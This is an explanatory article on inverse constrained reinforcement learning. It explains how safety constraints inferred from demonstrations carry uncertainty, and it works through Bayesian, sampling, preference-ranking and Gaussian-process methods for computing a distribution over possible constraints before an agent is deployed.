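# Uncertainty in learned safety constraints and the decision to deploy an agent

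## What is a learned safety constraint, and why does its uncertainty matter before deployment?

A safety constraint is a limit on what an autonomous agent may do, or on the states it may enter, regardless of the reward it would gain by crossing that limit. Engineers often write these limits by hand, for example by requiring a robot arm to stay inside its cage or a drone to stay below a certain height. A learned constraint is one that a program infers from data, usually recordings of people or machines that already behave safely. This work is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Inferring the constraint from recorded behaviour is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or ICRL.

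Recordings are finite, so the inference leaves some doubt about where the limit lies. Developers can keep only the constraint that fits best, or they can keep a probability distribution over all the constraints that might be the true one. The choice matters most before deployment, when developers can still collect more evidence or hold the agent back.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers keep an implicit minimum gap to the car ahead, based on the traffic, the rules of the road, the weather and social norms. An engineer has no table of these gaps to copy, but can get recordings of people driving. If no driver in a set of motorway recordings comes closer than 25 metres to the car ahead, 25 metres may be about the least these drivers would accept. Or they might accept 12 metres, but the road was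 so empty that nobody had any reason to close up. The recordings would look the same in both cases, but the difference will matter the first time the automated car has to merge into dense traffic.

The right gap also depends on traffic, speed and weather. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a motorway merge, where cars can close up in slow, heavy traffic and good weather but need more room at speed in bad weather. A fixed minimum distance learned from recordings could be "overly conservative or dangerously lax", depending on the conditions. One driving test bed in the survey, built on vehicle tracks from German motorways, uses a minimum gap of 20 metres in one task and a top speed of 40 metres per second in another. A gap of 20 metres is several car lengths of empty road in a queue at walking pace,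 but a car at that top speed covers it in half a second.

### The decision problem and its limits

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the car, the positions and speeds of all the vehicles nearby), a set of actions (accelerating, braking, steering), and transition probabilities for the state that follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward r(s, a) measures how well action a in state s serves the task. A cost c(s, a) measures how far it offends against the constraint, and a budget ε caps the total cost. The agent looks for the policy that will

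maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

Here E is the average over the randomness in the agent's choices and in the environment, the sums run over the time steps t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards and costs less weight. A process can have several constraints, each with its own cost and budget.

The budget ε sets how strict the constraint is. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, the agent may never incur any cost, and the constraint is hard. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and a single trajectory (the sequence of states and actions from one run) may exceed the budget as long as the average over runs stays within it. For example, "never drive closer than 20 metres" is a hard constraint, while "spend on average no more than two seconds per trip closer than 20 metres" is a soft one, because some trips may exceed two seconds.

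In practice, a constraint intended to be hard can be, strictly speaking, a severe soft one. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) set out to learn hard constraints with a neural network whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every action then has a cost above zero, and no policy could meet a budget of zero, so they use a very small positive budget instead.

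A separate constraint can transfer to a new environment better than a penalty subtracted from the reward, because the penalty needed to deter an agent depends on the rewards available. Liu, Xu and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. The shorter path earns 10 but passes through a dangerous state, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids it. Experts always take the longer path, which a learner can explain either by a constraint that forbids the dangerous state or by a penalty of more than 1 for entering it. With a penalty of 1.5, the shorter path is worth 8.5, so the learner copies the experts. In a second environment, the shorter path still earns 10 but the longer one earns only 8. An agent with the constraint still takes the longer path, but an agent with the penalty goes through the dangerous state because 8.5 is more than 8.

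*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which explains behaviour by a reward function alone, can fail to give a safe policy in a constrained problem. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained problems every optimal policy must choose some actions at random to use the full budget without exceeding it. In such cases, any reward function that the method could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraint.

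### Demonstrations as evidence

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert who is usually assumed to pursue a known reward while respecting an unknown constraint. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which an agent earns reward for getting close to a goal across a river. The lower of two bridges is the quicker route, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator in which the agent trains has no lion, so an agent trained on the reward alone will take the lower bridge and, in the real world, be eaten. The expert takes the upper bridge, even though that route earns less reward in the simulator. From this choice, the learner can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge, even if it never finds out what.

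Bayes' rule turns these clues into probabilities. The learner starts with a prior, P(C), the probability it gives each candidate constraint C before seeing any demonstrations. The likelihood, P(D | C), is the probability that the expert would have produced the demonstrations D if C were the true constraint. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior, P(C | D), the probability of each constraint given the demonstrations.

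Everything turns on the likelihood, since it encodes how experts behave. The usual choice in ICRL is the maximum-entropy model, which Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took over from earlier work on inferring rewards. For a trajectory τ with total reward r(τ),

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z(C) if τ respects C, and 0 if it does not,

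where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over every trajectory that respects C. The expert is noisily rational. Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, and worse ones still happen. The number β sets the amount of noise: at β = 0 the expert picks at random among the permitted trajectories, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The name comes from the fact that, of all distributions with the same average reward, this one is the most spread out.

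Because the formula gives zero probability to trajectories that violate a constraint, a single demonstration that passes through a state rules out every constraint that forbids it, however probable that constraint was before. Avoiding a state is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how much reward the expert could have gained by passing through it. Constraints consistent with all the demonstrations have the same numerator and differ only in Z(C). Forbidding high-reward trajectories makes Z(C) much smaller and so makes the expert's choice much more probable, while forbidding low-reward trajectories hardly changes Z(C).

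The zero likelihood also makes the model brittle. If one careless driver in the data set briefly follows too closely, the model assigns zero likelihood to the true constraint and to every other constraint that forbids what that driver did. Scobee and Sastry state that every demonstration must respect a constraint perfectly for their method to learn it. Otherwise, the method may learn a less restrictive constraint, which allows behavior that the true one forbids.

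The reward also has to be known, or nearly known, to infer a constraint from behaviour. If a driver avoids the coast road, the road may be closed, or the driver may dislike it. Different pairs of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour equally well, and most ICRL methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming the reward is known. That may be reasonable for a robot whose task is to cover distance, but it is a strong assumption for human drivers, who share rules about gaps and lanes but differ in their routes and styles. Lindner and colleagues drop the assumption for this reason.

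The remaining uncertainty is of two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment. The car ahead may brake suddenly, so a driver who means to keep 20 metres will sometimes end up at 15, and more recordings will not prevent this. (The maximum-entropy formula above holds exactly only when actions have deterministic outcomes, which Scobee and Sastry, and also Anwar and colleagues, list among the limits of their methods.) Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge. In ICRL, as Liu, Xu and colleagues explain, it arises where the constraint model is applied to states and actions outside the range of its training data.

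An example in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) helps distinguish two quantities that both look like probabilities. Let φ be the fraction of people who would judge a particular lane change safe. If φ is 0.7, people disagree, and showing the learner more trajectories won't change that. A learner that has seen few trajectories may also be unsure whether φ is 0.7 or 0.4. This second uncertainty is epistemic, and it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. A model that outputs 0.7 without specifying which quantity this is leaves out the uncertainty that a developer could reduce by collecting more demonstrations.

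### How single-constraint estimates arose

The first methods produced a single estimate of the constraint rather than a distribution. Scobee and Sastry observe that if all constraints are equally probable beforehand, the most probable constraint after the demonstrations is the one with the highest likelihood, so they look for that one. By the argument about Z(C), this means ruling out as much as possible of the behaviour expected from an unconstrained expert, without ruling out anything an expert actually did.

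If any set of states and actions may be a constraint, the best-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain. Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid this: a library of plausible constraints, a penalty on the size of the constraint, and a greedy search, which is the one they adopt. The search starts with nothing forbidden. At each step it adds the single state, action or feature whose prohibition rules out the largest share of the behaviour the model predicts, and it stops when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure the fit by how far the distribution of trajectories the model predicts is from the distribution in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

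One test used a simulated grid of 9 by 9 cells, in which an agent moves from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. With 100 demonstrations, the search found constraints that agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the right-hand corner would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from the data was little evidence of a constraint, and the method left the move allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely but included many constraints that did not exist.

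In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The volunteers' true reward was unknown, so the researchers derived a nominal reward from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. It also missed some of the squares that the obstacle covered, though the squares it did mark made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of the obstacle at the risk of more false marks.

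Anwar and colleagues extended the idea to continuous movement, where the possible states can't all be listed. They train a neural network to output how permissible each action is in each state. In each round of training, an agent learns a policy under the current estimate of the constraint. The researchers then compare its trajectories with the expert's and adjust the network to lower the permissibility of what the agent does but the expert does not. An extra term in the objective favors higher permissibility, to keep the network from forbidding more than the data require. They tested the method on two simulated robots, one with 18 state dimensions and one with 113, for which running backwards is the easy way to earn reward. The region more than three units behind the starting point was off limits. The agents learned to respect the limit and did about as well as the experts.

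Another experiment in the same paper shows that an estimated constraint can be too cautious. Anwar and colleagues took the constraint learned with one robot and applied it to a simpler robot with a different task and to the original robot with two of its legs disabled. With their own method, the new robots reached expert performance. With constraints from two simpler methods, they committed no violations but earned less reward than a robot that was not given the constraint and was stopped whenever it broke it. The simpler methods had probably forbidden too much, as Anwar and colleagues suggest. All three methods would have looked equally good if judged only by the number of violations.

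This is why Liu, Luo and colleagues score a learned constraint by its violation rate, which is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint, and by the reward the agent collects before its first violation. Both measures require knowing the true constraint, and nobody knows it for human drivers. For their benchmark, the researchers therefore impose their own constraints, train artificial experts to obey them, and hide the constraints from the learning methods. This is sensible, but it means that most of the evidence on whether these methods find the right constraint comes from settings where researchers chose the constraint themselves.

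### Three routes, worked in full

A toy example shows what a single estimate leaves out. A driver can reach a destination by route A, B or C, with rewards of 10, 8 and 4. Route B is certainly allowed. Routes A and C are each independently off limits with prior probability 1/2, so there are four candidate constraints, each with prior probability 1/4. The learner sees three demonstrations, and the driver takes B in all of them. β is 1.

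If nothing is off limits, the chance that one trip takes B is e⁸ / (e¹⁰ + e⁸ + e⁴), or about 0.119, since most trips would take A. If only A is off limits, the chance is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴), or about 0.982. The same method gives the chance in the other two cases. Cubing each chance gives the likelihood of the three demonstrations, and because the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by the sum of all four gives the posterior.

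| Off limits | One trip takes B | All three trips take B | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor C | 0.119 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |
| A only | 0.982 | 0.947 | 0.4855 |
| C only | 0.119 | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |
| Both A and C | 1 | 1 | 0.5127 |

Adding the rows in which A is off limits gives a posterior probability of 0.998, and adding those in which C is off limits gives 0.514. The demonstrations make it nearly certain that A is off limits, because a driver free to take A would very probably have done so at least once in three trips. They provide almost no information about C, whose probability of being off limits rose only from 0.5 to 0.514. If the prior for C had been 0.1, the posterior would be about 0.105.

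The single most probable constraint is the last row, which puts both routes off limits. This is well founded for A, but the probability that C is off limits is close to one half, and the estimate itself doesn't show the difference. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search does no better, though it gets the opposite result for C. Forbidding A improves the fit by about 2.1 on their measure, and forbidding C after that improves it by about 0.018. With the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, the search stops after A and leaves C allowed. Two reasonable procedures therefore disagree about C, and neither output shows that nobody knows whether C is off limits. The grid world's missing diagonal move is a larger example of the same problem.

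More demonstrations of trips by B raise the probability that C is off limits only slowly, because a driver free to take C would do so on about one trip in fifty-five. It takes 163 trips, all by B, for that probability to pass 0.95. A single trip by C would show that C is allowed.

Even this slow progress depends on the driver being imperfect. A flawless optimiser would never take C while B is open, whether or not C is allowed, so the probability would stay at exactly 1/2 after any number of demonstrations. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out the true constraint. The doubt about C is still epistemic, because other evidence, such as a map or a phone call, would remove it. A driver who makes more mistakes provides more information about C here. With β at 0.5, the same three trips give 0.593 for C, while the figure for A falls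 to 0.979.

The probability that A is off limits depends on the assumed reward. If A is worth 7 to the driver instead of 10, because of a toll, for example, then B was the best route even if A was allowed, and the three trips are much weaker evidence that A is off limits. The probability drops from 0.998 to 0.718, but a learner that still assumes a reward of 10 will keep reporting 0.998.

### Reasons to want the distribution before deployment

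Route C seems harmless while B is open, because a reward-maximizing agent would not take it. The problem arises in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Suppose that B closes for roadworks in the agent's first week. C is now the obvious alternative, and whether the agent breaks a safety constraint depends on whether C is allowed, which the developers had no reason to consider. An agent with the greedy estimate drives down C, while an agent with the most probable constraint stays where it is. In both cases, the developers treated the learned constraint as knowledge, although its verdict on C was no more reliable than a coin toss.

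Safe demonstrations, by design, stay within the permitted limit. A careful driver, for example, does not follow at 3 metres to show that 3 metres is too close. The learner therefore has to infer what is forbidden from what is absent from the data. But a behaviour may be absent because it is dangerous, because it is pointless, or because the occasion for it never came up. The likelihood can separate the first reason from the others only where the forbidden behaviour would have earned a high reward.

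Several constraints usually fit the same demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues give the example of a path that bends around the middle of a grid. A barrier across the middle row would explain the detour, but so would the same barrier with more rows closed at the top or bottom, where the expert had no reason to go. For this reason, they call ICRL "essentially an ill-posed problem". The common remedy is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. This keeps the method from forbidding everything the expert didn't do, but it is questionable as a safety policy because it treats every ambiguous case as permitted. The preference comes from the method's designer, and nothing in the data makes a smaller constraint more likely to be the true one.

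Lindner and colleagues take the opposite approach and ask which policies the demonstrations guarantee to be safe. They describe each safe policy by its average features, such as how close it comes to other cars, and assume that costs are weighted sums of these features. If two policies both stay within the budget, then so does one that follows the first on some trips and the second on the others, since its average cost lies between theirs. All mixtures of the demonstrated policies are therefore safe. They also prove that for any policy outside these mixtures, there are rewards and constraints under which every demonstration would be optimal and that policy would be unsafe. Without further assumptions, safe demonstrations therefore cannot certify any policy beyond their own mixtures.

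The smallest constraint that fits permits everything in the disputed region, and the largest permits none of it. A distribution helps here because it can show which parts of the region are nearly settled, like route A, and which are still open, like route C. But it requires assumptions about the expert's rationality and the reward that Lindner and colleagues do not make, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

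The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. An error towards caution forbids something harmless, so the agent loses reward, while an error towards permission allows something dangerous. In the closed-road example, staying put when C is allowed forfeits a reward of 4. Let L be the loss from taking C when it is off limits. If the probability that C is off limits is 0.514, the two expected losses balance when L is about 3.8, so the agent should go if L is smaller than that. If L is 1,000, the agent should go only when the probability that C is off limits is below 0.4 per cent. Comparing expected losses is one of several competing rules for acting under uncertainty, and it requires a probability, which a single estimated constraint does not supply.

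Reducing the distribution to its average loses some of the benefit of having a distribution. Subramanian and colleagues note that earlier Bayesian methods used the posterior mean as their estimate, and that the mean isn't guaranteed to be at least as strict as the true constraint. An average treats errors that make the constraint too strict the same as errors that make it too lenient. They add that the mean also doesn't reflect how many demonstrations it is based on, so five trajectories and five thousand can produce the same estimate.

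Caution has drawbacks too. The transferred constraints that kept Anwar and colleagues' robots from any violation also kept them from doing their job, and a car that leaves 100 metres in every queue will make little progress. But people can correct an overly cautious constraint after deployment. If a car keeps too large a gap, it annoys the people behind it, and its developers can study the logs and loosen the limit. A constraint that is too loose can cause harm that nobody has a chance to correct. In the simulators where researchers test these methods, a violation ends the episode and a new one begins. Outside the simulator, there is no second episode for the agent on the lower bridge, or for a patient who receives an excessive dose, which Liu, Xu and colleagues mention among the risks of reinforcement learning in medicine.

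Before deployment, a developer who sees 0.514 next to route C can ask someone, record more drivers on days when B is shut, or keep the agent off C until they know whether it is allowed. After deployment, the first evidence of a constraint may be the agent's violation of it. Subramanian and colleagues report that practitioners want to know how much confidence a learned constraint deserves before they decide to use it, and when they need to collect more demonstrations.

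## How is a probability distribution over possible constraints computed?

The three-route example had only four candidate constraints, so scoring them all took a few lines of arithmetic. Scobee and Sastry's grid has 81 cells. If any set of cells may be off limits, there are 2⁸¹ candidates, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and a computer scoring a million per second would need about 77 billion years to get through them. To avoid scoring every candidate, practical methods either draw a sample in which probable constraints appear more often than improbable ones, or assume a mathematical form for the distribution that reduces the posterior to a formula.

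### Sampling constraints on a grid

*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) uses sampling. Its method, Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning (BICRL), represents a constraint as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per state and a one marking each forbidden state. It infers both the string and a penalty λ, which measures how strongly the expert avoids those states. The method requires the reward and transition probabilities to be known, and again assumes that the expert is noisily rational.

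To score a candidate, the algorithm works out how such an expert would behave if that candidate were true. Liu, Xu and colleagues set out the calculation, which runs backwards from the last time step. With a finite penalty it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − λF(s, a) + E[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Here F(s, a) is 1 if action a leads into a forbidden state and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and E averages over where the action might lead. Q(s, a) is the worth of an action to an expert who will go on choosing noisily afterwards, and V(s) is a softened maximum over the available actions. The expert takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Multiplying these probabilities over the steps of a demonstration gives its likelihood, apart from a factor for the environment's own randomness. That factor is the same under every candidate, so it cancels when the algorithm compares two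 of them. This is why the method can handle random outcomes. (Liu, Xu and colleagues multiply λ by the logarithm of zero for a forbidden state. Taken literally, that makes every penalty infinite and leaves λ with nothing to do.)

The finite penalty limits how much one careless demonstration can change the probability that a constraint exists. Suppose a driver at a junction can turn left, which is worth 2 but crosses a cell that may be forbidden, or turn right, which is worth 1 and avoids the cell. If the cell is allowed, the driver turns right with probability e / (e² + e), or 0.27. If it is forbidden with a penalty of 5, the left turn is worth −3 and the driver turns right with probability 0.98. One right turn raises the probability that the cell is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.785, whereas one left turn lowers it to 0.024. Nine right turns and one left turn raise it from 0.5 to 0.9996. Under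 the hard-constraint formula, the single left turn would set it to zero permanently.

Because the likelihood is a product over separate steps, a usable value can be computed even from recordings with gaps or from unconnected state-action pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues count this among the method's main advantages, along with its tolerance of imperfect demonstrations.

The sampler is a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm, which moves between candidates so that, in the long run, the time it spends at each one is proportional to that candidate's posterior probability. At each step, it makes a small change to the current candidate, typically by flipping one digit or changing the penalty by a random amount, and scores the result. If the new candidate is at least as probable as the current one, the sampler moves to it. If the new candidate is less probable, the sampler moves with a probability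 equal to the new score divided by the current score, and otherwise stays at the current candidate for another step. For example, it accepts a candidate half as probable as the current one half the time. Because the sampler uses only ratios of scores, it never has to compute the sum over all 2⁸¹ candidates that Bayes' rule would otherwise require.

The visited candidates can be summarised by the most probable constraint, which is the single best string, or by the posterior mean, which averages the strings digit by digit. The posterior mean gives each state the share of the sample in which it was forbidden. These shares are easy to read as a map, but the map doesn't show how the states depend on one another. Suppose a shortcut runs through two cells, x and y, and the expert always goes the long way round. A ban on x, on y or on both would explain this. If these three constraints are equally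 probable and the data almost rule out the fourth, in which neither cell is forbidden, then the posterior mean is about two thirds for each cell. Anyone who treated the two cells as independent would calculate about a one-in-nine chance that the shortcut is open, although hardly any candidate in the sample leaves it open.

In the shortcut example, a chain that flips one digit at a time can get from "x only" to "y only" only through "both" or "neither". Here "both" is probable enough for the chain to cross. If all the candidates in between are very improbable, the chain can stay on one explanation for a whole run and never visit an equally good one, and the sample will look more certain than the data warrant. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next, which also risks overstating certainty. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if each run uses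 new demonstrations, but reusing the same ones would count them twice.

Most of the computation in each step is the backward calculation. Flipping one digit can alter the expert's behaviour anywhere on the grid, so the algorithm has to redo the calculation over all states and actions for every candidate, including those it then rejects. To reduce this computation, Papadimitriou and colleagues propose a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines them into a global estimate. For example, dividing 81 cells into nine blocks of nine would leave nine lists of 512 candidates, or 4,608 in all. But dividing the domain could lose some information. If x lies in one block and y in the next, two separate inferences cannot represent the fact that at least one of the two cells is forbidden.

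Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, which return a single estimate, and that the resulting policies are safer. This is good evidence that the posterior is centred in the right place, but it doesn't test the spread, because a comparison with single estimates can't show whether states given a 0.7 probability of being forbidden are forbidden seven times in ten. Liu, Xu and colleagues add that the method was validated mainly in discrete state spaces.

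### Learning from ranked groups of recordings

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses recordings of mixed quality, including some that break the constraint, to get direct evidence of what lies beyond the limit. A person sorts the recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the algorithm looks for the constraints that best explain the sorting.

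The reward in their model is a known part plus unknown penalties. Each feature of a state, such as lying inside a marked region, has a switch that is 1 if the feature is a constraint and 0 if it is harmless, and a weight for how bad it is. BICRL has one penalty for everything, whereas here hitting a tree branch and hitting a pedestrian (the paper's example) can have very different ones. The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between pairs. If Rᵢ is the mean reward per time step of recording i, then

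P(i is preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)).

The denominator covers only the two recordings. In the maximum-entropy model, the equivalent term covers every trajectory the expert might have taken, so a method like BICRL must compute a new policy for each candidate. Here, scoring a candidate only requires adding up the rewards of existing recordings. The inference needs no model of the dynamics, and the recordings can come from unskilled demonstrators. However, it assumes that the judgements of the person sorting the recordings follow the reward, with some noise.

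The basic model cannot express that one recording is much worse than another. Papadimitriou and Brown add a margin m, which they subtract from the preferred recording's exponent. With β at 1 and a difference of 3 in mean reward, the model without a margin gives the preference a probability of 0.95, so larger penalties would barely improve the fit. With a margin of 2.9, the probability falls to 0.52, and the difference has to grow to 5.9 to bring it back to 0.95. The expert supplies only a rough ratio, for example that the gap between bad and very bad is four times the gap between good and bad. The researchers run the inference with several sets of margins and keep the set whose inferred rewards come closest to that ratio.

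At each step, the sampler described above picks a feature at random, either flips the feature's switch or adds Gaussian noise to its weight, and then accepts or rejects the change.

In one test, a simulated point moved across a plane towards a goal, past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. The algorithm received 60 recordings in each of three groups and correctly identified which two of four features were constraints. A Bayesian preference method without the switches also put weight on features that should have had none. The estimate for the red region improved further after the researchers tuned the margins.

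The ranked-groups method was compared with an earlier one, Inverse Constraint Learning, on two simulated running robots. One robot was penalized for going beyond position 8 and the other for going beyond position 10, and the algorithm had to find that position. The ranked-groups method had mean squared errors of 0.07 and 0.20, or typical misses of about 0.3 and 0.4 units. Inverse Constraint Learning, which alternates between learning a policy and adjusting the constraint, had errors of 70 and 103, or misses of about 8 and 10 units, so it had put the limit roughly at the starting line. It also took around six hours per run, against just under an hour for the ranked-groups method. The reported running times differ by factors of six and seven, which is less than the order of magnitude claimed in the paper.

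The two methods received different information, though. The ranking method had 100 good recordings and 100 labelled as bad. Its competitor had 200 supposedly good recordings, some of which broke the constraint but weren't labelled as doing so. Much of the difference in results may come from the labels. In all four test environments, the recordings came from trained artificial agents, and in the point-mass test the researchers took the ratio of the gaps from the true rewards. The tests therefore don't measure how consistently a person would sort 180 recordings.

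The posterior from this method is likely to be narrower than it should be, because the likelihood multiplies the pairs as if they were independent evidence. Three groups of 60 recordings give 10,800 pairs, but each of the 180 recordings appears in 120 of them. Papadimitriou and Brown return the most probable constraint and mention using the posterior's spread as future work.

### Continuous spaces and the Gaussian process

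In a continuous space, a constraint is a region, and the states can't be listed in a finite string. Dividing each dimension into ten intervals gives 100 cells in two dimensions, but 10¹⁸ cells in the 18-dimensional space of the smaller of the two robots that Anwar and colleagues used. A sampler that flips one cell at a time would need at least 10¹⁸ steps to try each cell once, and it would have to compute a policy at every step. Liu, Xu and colleagues call this sampling intractable and describe extending BICRL to continuous domains as an open problem.

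One solution is to fix the region's shape in advance and sample only a few numbers that describe the region. Papadimitriou and Brown did this with a single position on a line. Subramanian and colleagues describe another solution, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, keep the shape open. They describe the constraint by an unknown function g, which is zero or negative where the robot may go and positive where it may not, so the edge is where g equals zero. Their prior over g is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function gives the value expected at each point before any data. A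 covariance function, or kernel k, specifies how closely the values at two points go together, and it usually falls off with the distance between them. Given observed values Y at points X, the posterior at a new point z has, for a prior mean of zero,

mean = k(z, X) K⁻¹ Y,
variance = k(z, z) − k(z, X) K⁻¹ k(X, z),

where K is the matrix of covariances between the observed points, plus a term for noise. No sampler is necessary.

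Nobody observes g, because a recording shows only where the robot went. Chou and colleagues get values of g from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold for any locally optimal solution to a constrained problem. For example, someone taking the shortest way round a pond walks straight over open ground, so where the path curves, something must be keeping the walker from cutting the corner. Under the KKT conditions, the pull towards lower cost at every time step must balance the push of the constraints that the path is touching. A number called a multiplier gives the strength of each constraint's push, which is zero if the path isn't touching that constraint.

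For each time step, the algorithm removes the push of the unknown constraint and checks whether the known ones, such as the vehicle's dynamics and the limits on its controls, can balance the pull by themselves. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be tight there, so the path lies exactly on the edge and g is zero. The constraint can also be tight without this check detecting it. If the edge is straight and the shortest path runs along it, crossing it wouldn't shorten the path, so there is no push to detect.

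The direction of the missing push gives the direction of the gradient of g, which points straight across the edge into the forbidden region. It doesn't give the gradient's steepness, because a steep constraint with a small multiplier and a gentle one with a large multiplier can balance the pull equally well. Chou and colleagues set the multiplier to 1 and accept that the gradient may be off by a positive factor. They then test whether any other direction would also satisfy the conditions and discard the points where one would. These checks are small optimisation problems, which they solved in half a second. In a test with a simulated car on hilly ground, the checks correctly discarded a path that curved only because of how the car steers.

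The surviving points go into the Gaussian process as places where g is zero and increases in a known direction. An extra term in the training objective keeps the recorded paths on the permitted side by a chosen number of standard deviations.

The posterior variance at a point depends on the kernel and on how far the point is from the data. The observed values Y affect only the posterior mean. For example, with one tight point whose gradient is known, and a kernel with a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 1 metre, the standard deviation of g is 0.16 half a metre from the edge and 0.51 at 1 metre. At 3 metres it is 1.00, the same as with no data. This uncertainty is epistemic in the sense that a tight point nearby would reduce it. It leaves out doubt about whether the demonstrator was optimal, whether the cost function is right, and whether the kernel suits the constraint.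 The method assumes all three, and also that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the true constraint is a draw from the Gaussian process.

To plan new trajectories, Chou and colleagues impose a chance constraint, which requires the whole trajectory to be safe with at least a stated probability. Their planner grows a tree of paths from the starting point by picking random targets and steering towards them. Before it adds a point, it calculates the probability that g is zero or less at every point on the path so far. Checking each point separately would not be enough, because a path of 50 independent points, each safe with probability 0.99, would be safe with probability 0.61. Neighbouring points aren't independent, and the joint calculation accounts for their dependence exactly.

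With the required probability of safety set at 0.9, all five plans for the car and all six for a simulated quadrotor avoiding a tree-like obstacle satisfied the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to confirm that figure, since a planner with a safety rate of 0.8 would produce eleven safe plans in a row about 9 per cent of the time. Planning took an average of three minutes for the car and 90 seconds for the quadrotor.

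The researchers also counted misclassified states, first using only the posterior mean of g and then adding a buffer, so that a state counts as safe only if the mean is at least 2.33 standard deviations below zero. This threshold corresponds to a 99 per cent probability that a single state is safe. The last column gives the false-safe rate of an earlier method that builds the forbidden region out of boxes.

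| Simulated test | False safe, mean only (%) | False unsafe, mean only (%) | False safe, with buffer (%) | False unsafe, with buffer (%) | False safe, boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside of a cup | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Car on hilly ground | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 66.3 | 5.9 |
| Quadrotor, two boxes | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.000 | 37.8 | 14.9 |
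| Arm with three links | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 73.5 | 17.2 |

The mean alone does well on all five tests. In the two-box test, the box method got everything right because the researchers had specified that the obstacle consisted of two boxes. The buffer nearly eliminates the dangerous errors, but it pushes the false-unsafe rate above 65 per cent in three of the tests. Chou and colleagues see this as potentially desirable because it keeps plans close to the demonstrations. The high rate also means that most of the useful result comes from a small region around the data.

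The quadrotor has 12 state dimensions, but its constraint depends only on position, so the Gaussian process has three input dimensions for the quadrotor and two for the car. The number of demonstrations ranged from four for the cup to 25 for the tree. More data would increase the computation time, because K has a row for every observed value and for every component of every gradient. A hundred tight points in three dimensions make 400 rows, and the time to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size.

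Requiring deterministic dynamics excludes many real systems. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (2025) extends the KKT approach to random dynamics and to demonstrators who only partially observe the state. It assumes that all the recordings come from a single feedback rule, designed to respect the constraint even under the worst possible noise. However, it again requires constraints of a known parametric form, and it searches for constraints consistent with the recordings rather than using a Gaussian process over their shape.

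### What the prior decides

Where the demonstrations carry no information, every candidate constraint has the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior. This follows from Bayes' rule, whichever algorithm is used.

According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, BICRL starts from an uninformative prior. If that means the same probability for every string of zeros and ones, then each cell is independently forbidden with probability 1/2. On a grid of 81 cells, the expected number of forbidden cells is then 40.5, and the total has a probability of about 95 per cent of falling between 32 and 49. That is a strong assumption, and an odd one for most maps. With a prior of 0.05 per cell, the expected number is about four, which seems closer to a room with some furniture in it. But this prior also gives every cell on which there is no data a 95 per cent probability of being safe, with no observations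 to support it. An agent willing to accept a 10 per cent risk per cell would enter all of these cells under the 0.05 prior and none of them under the 1/2 prior.

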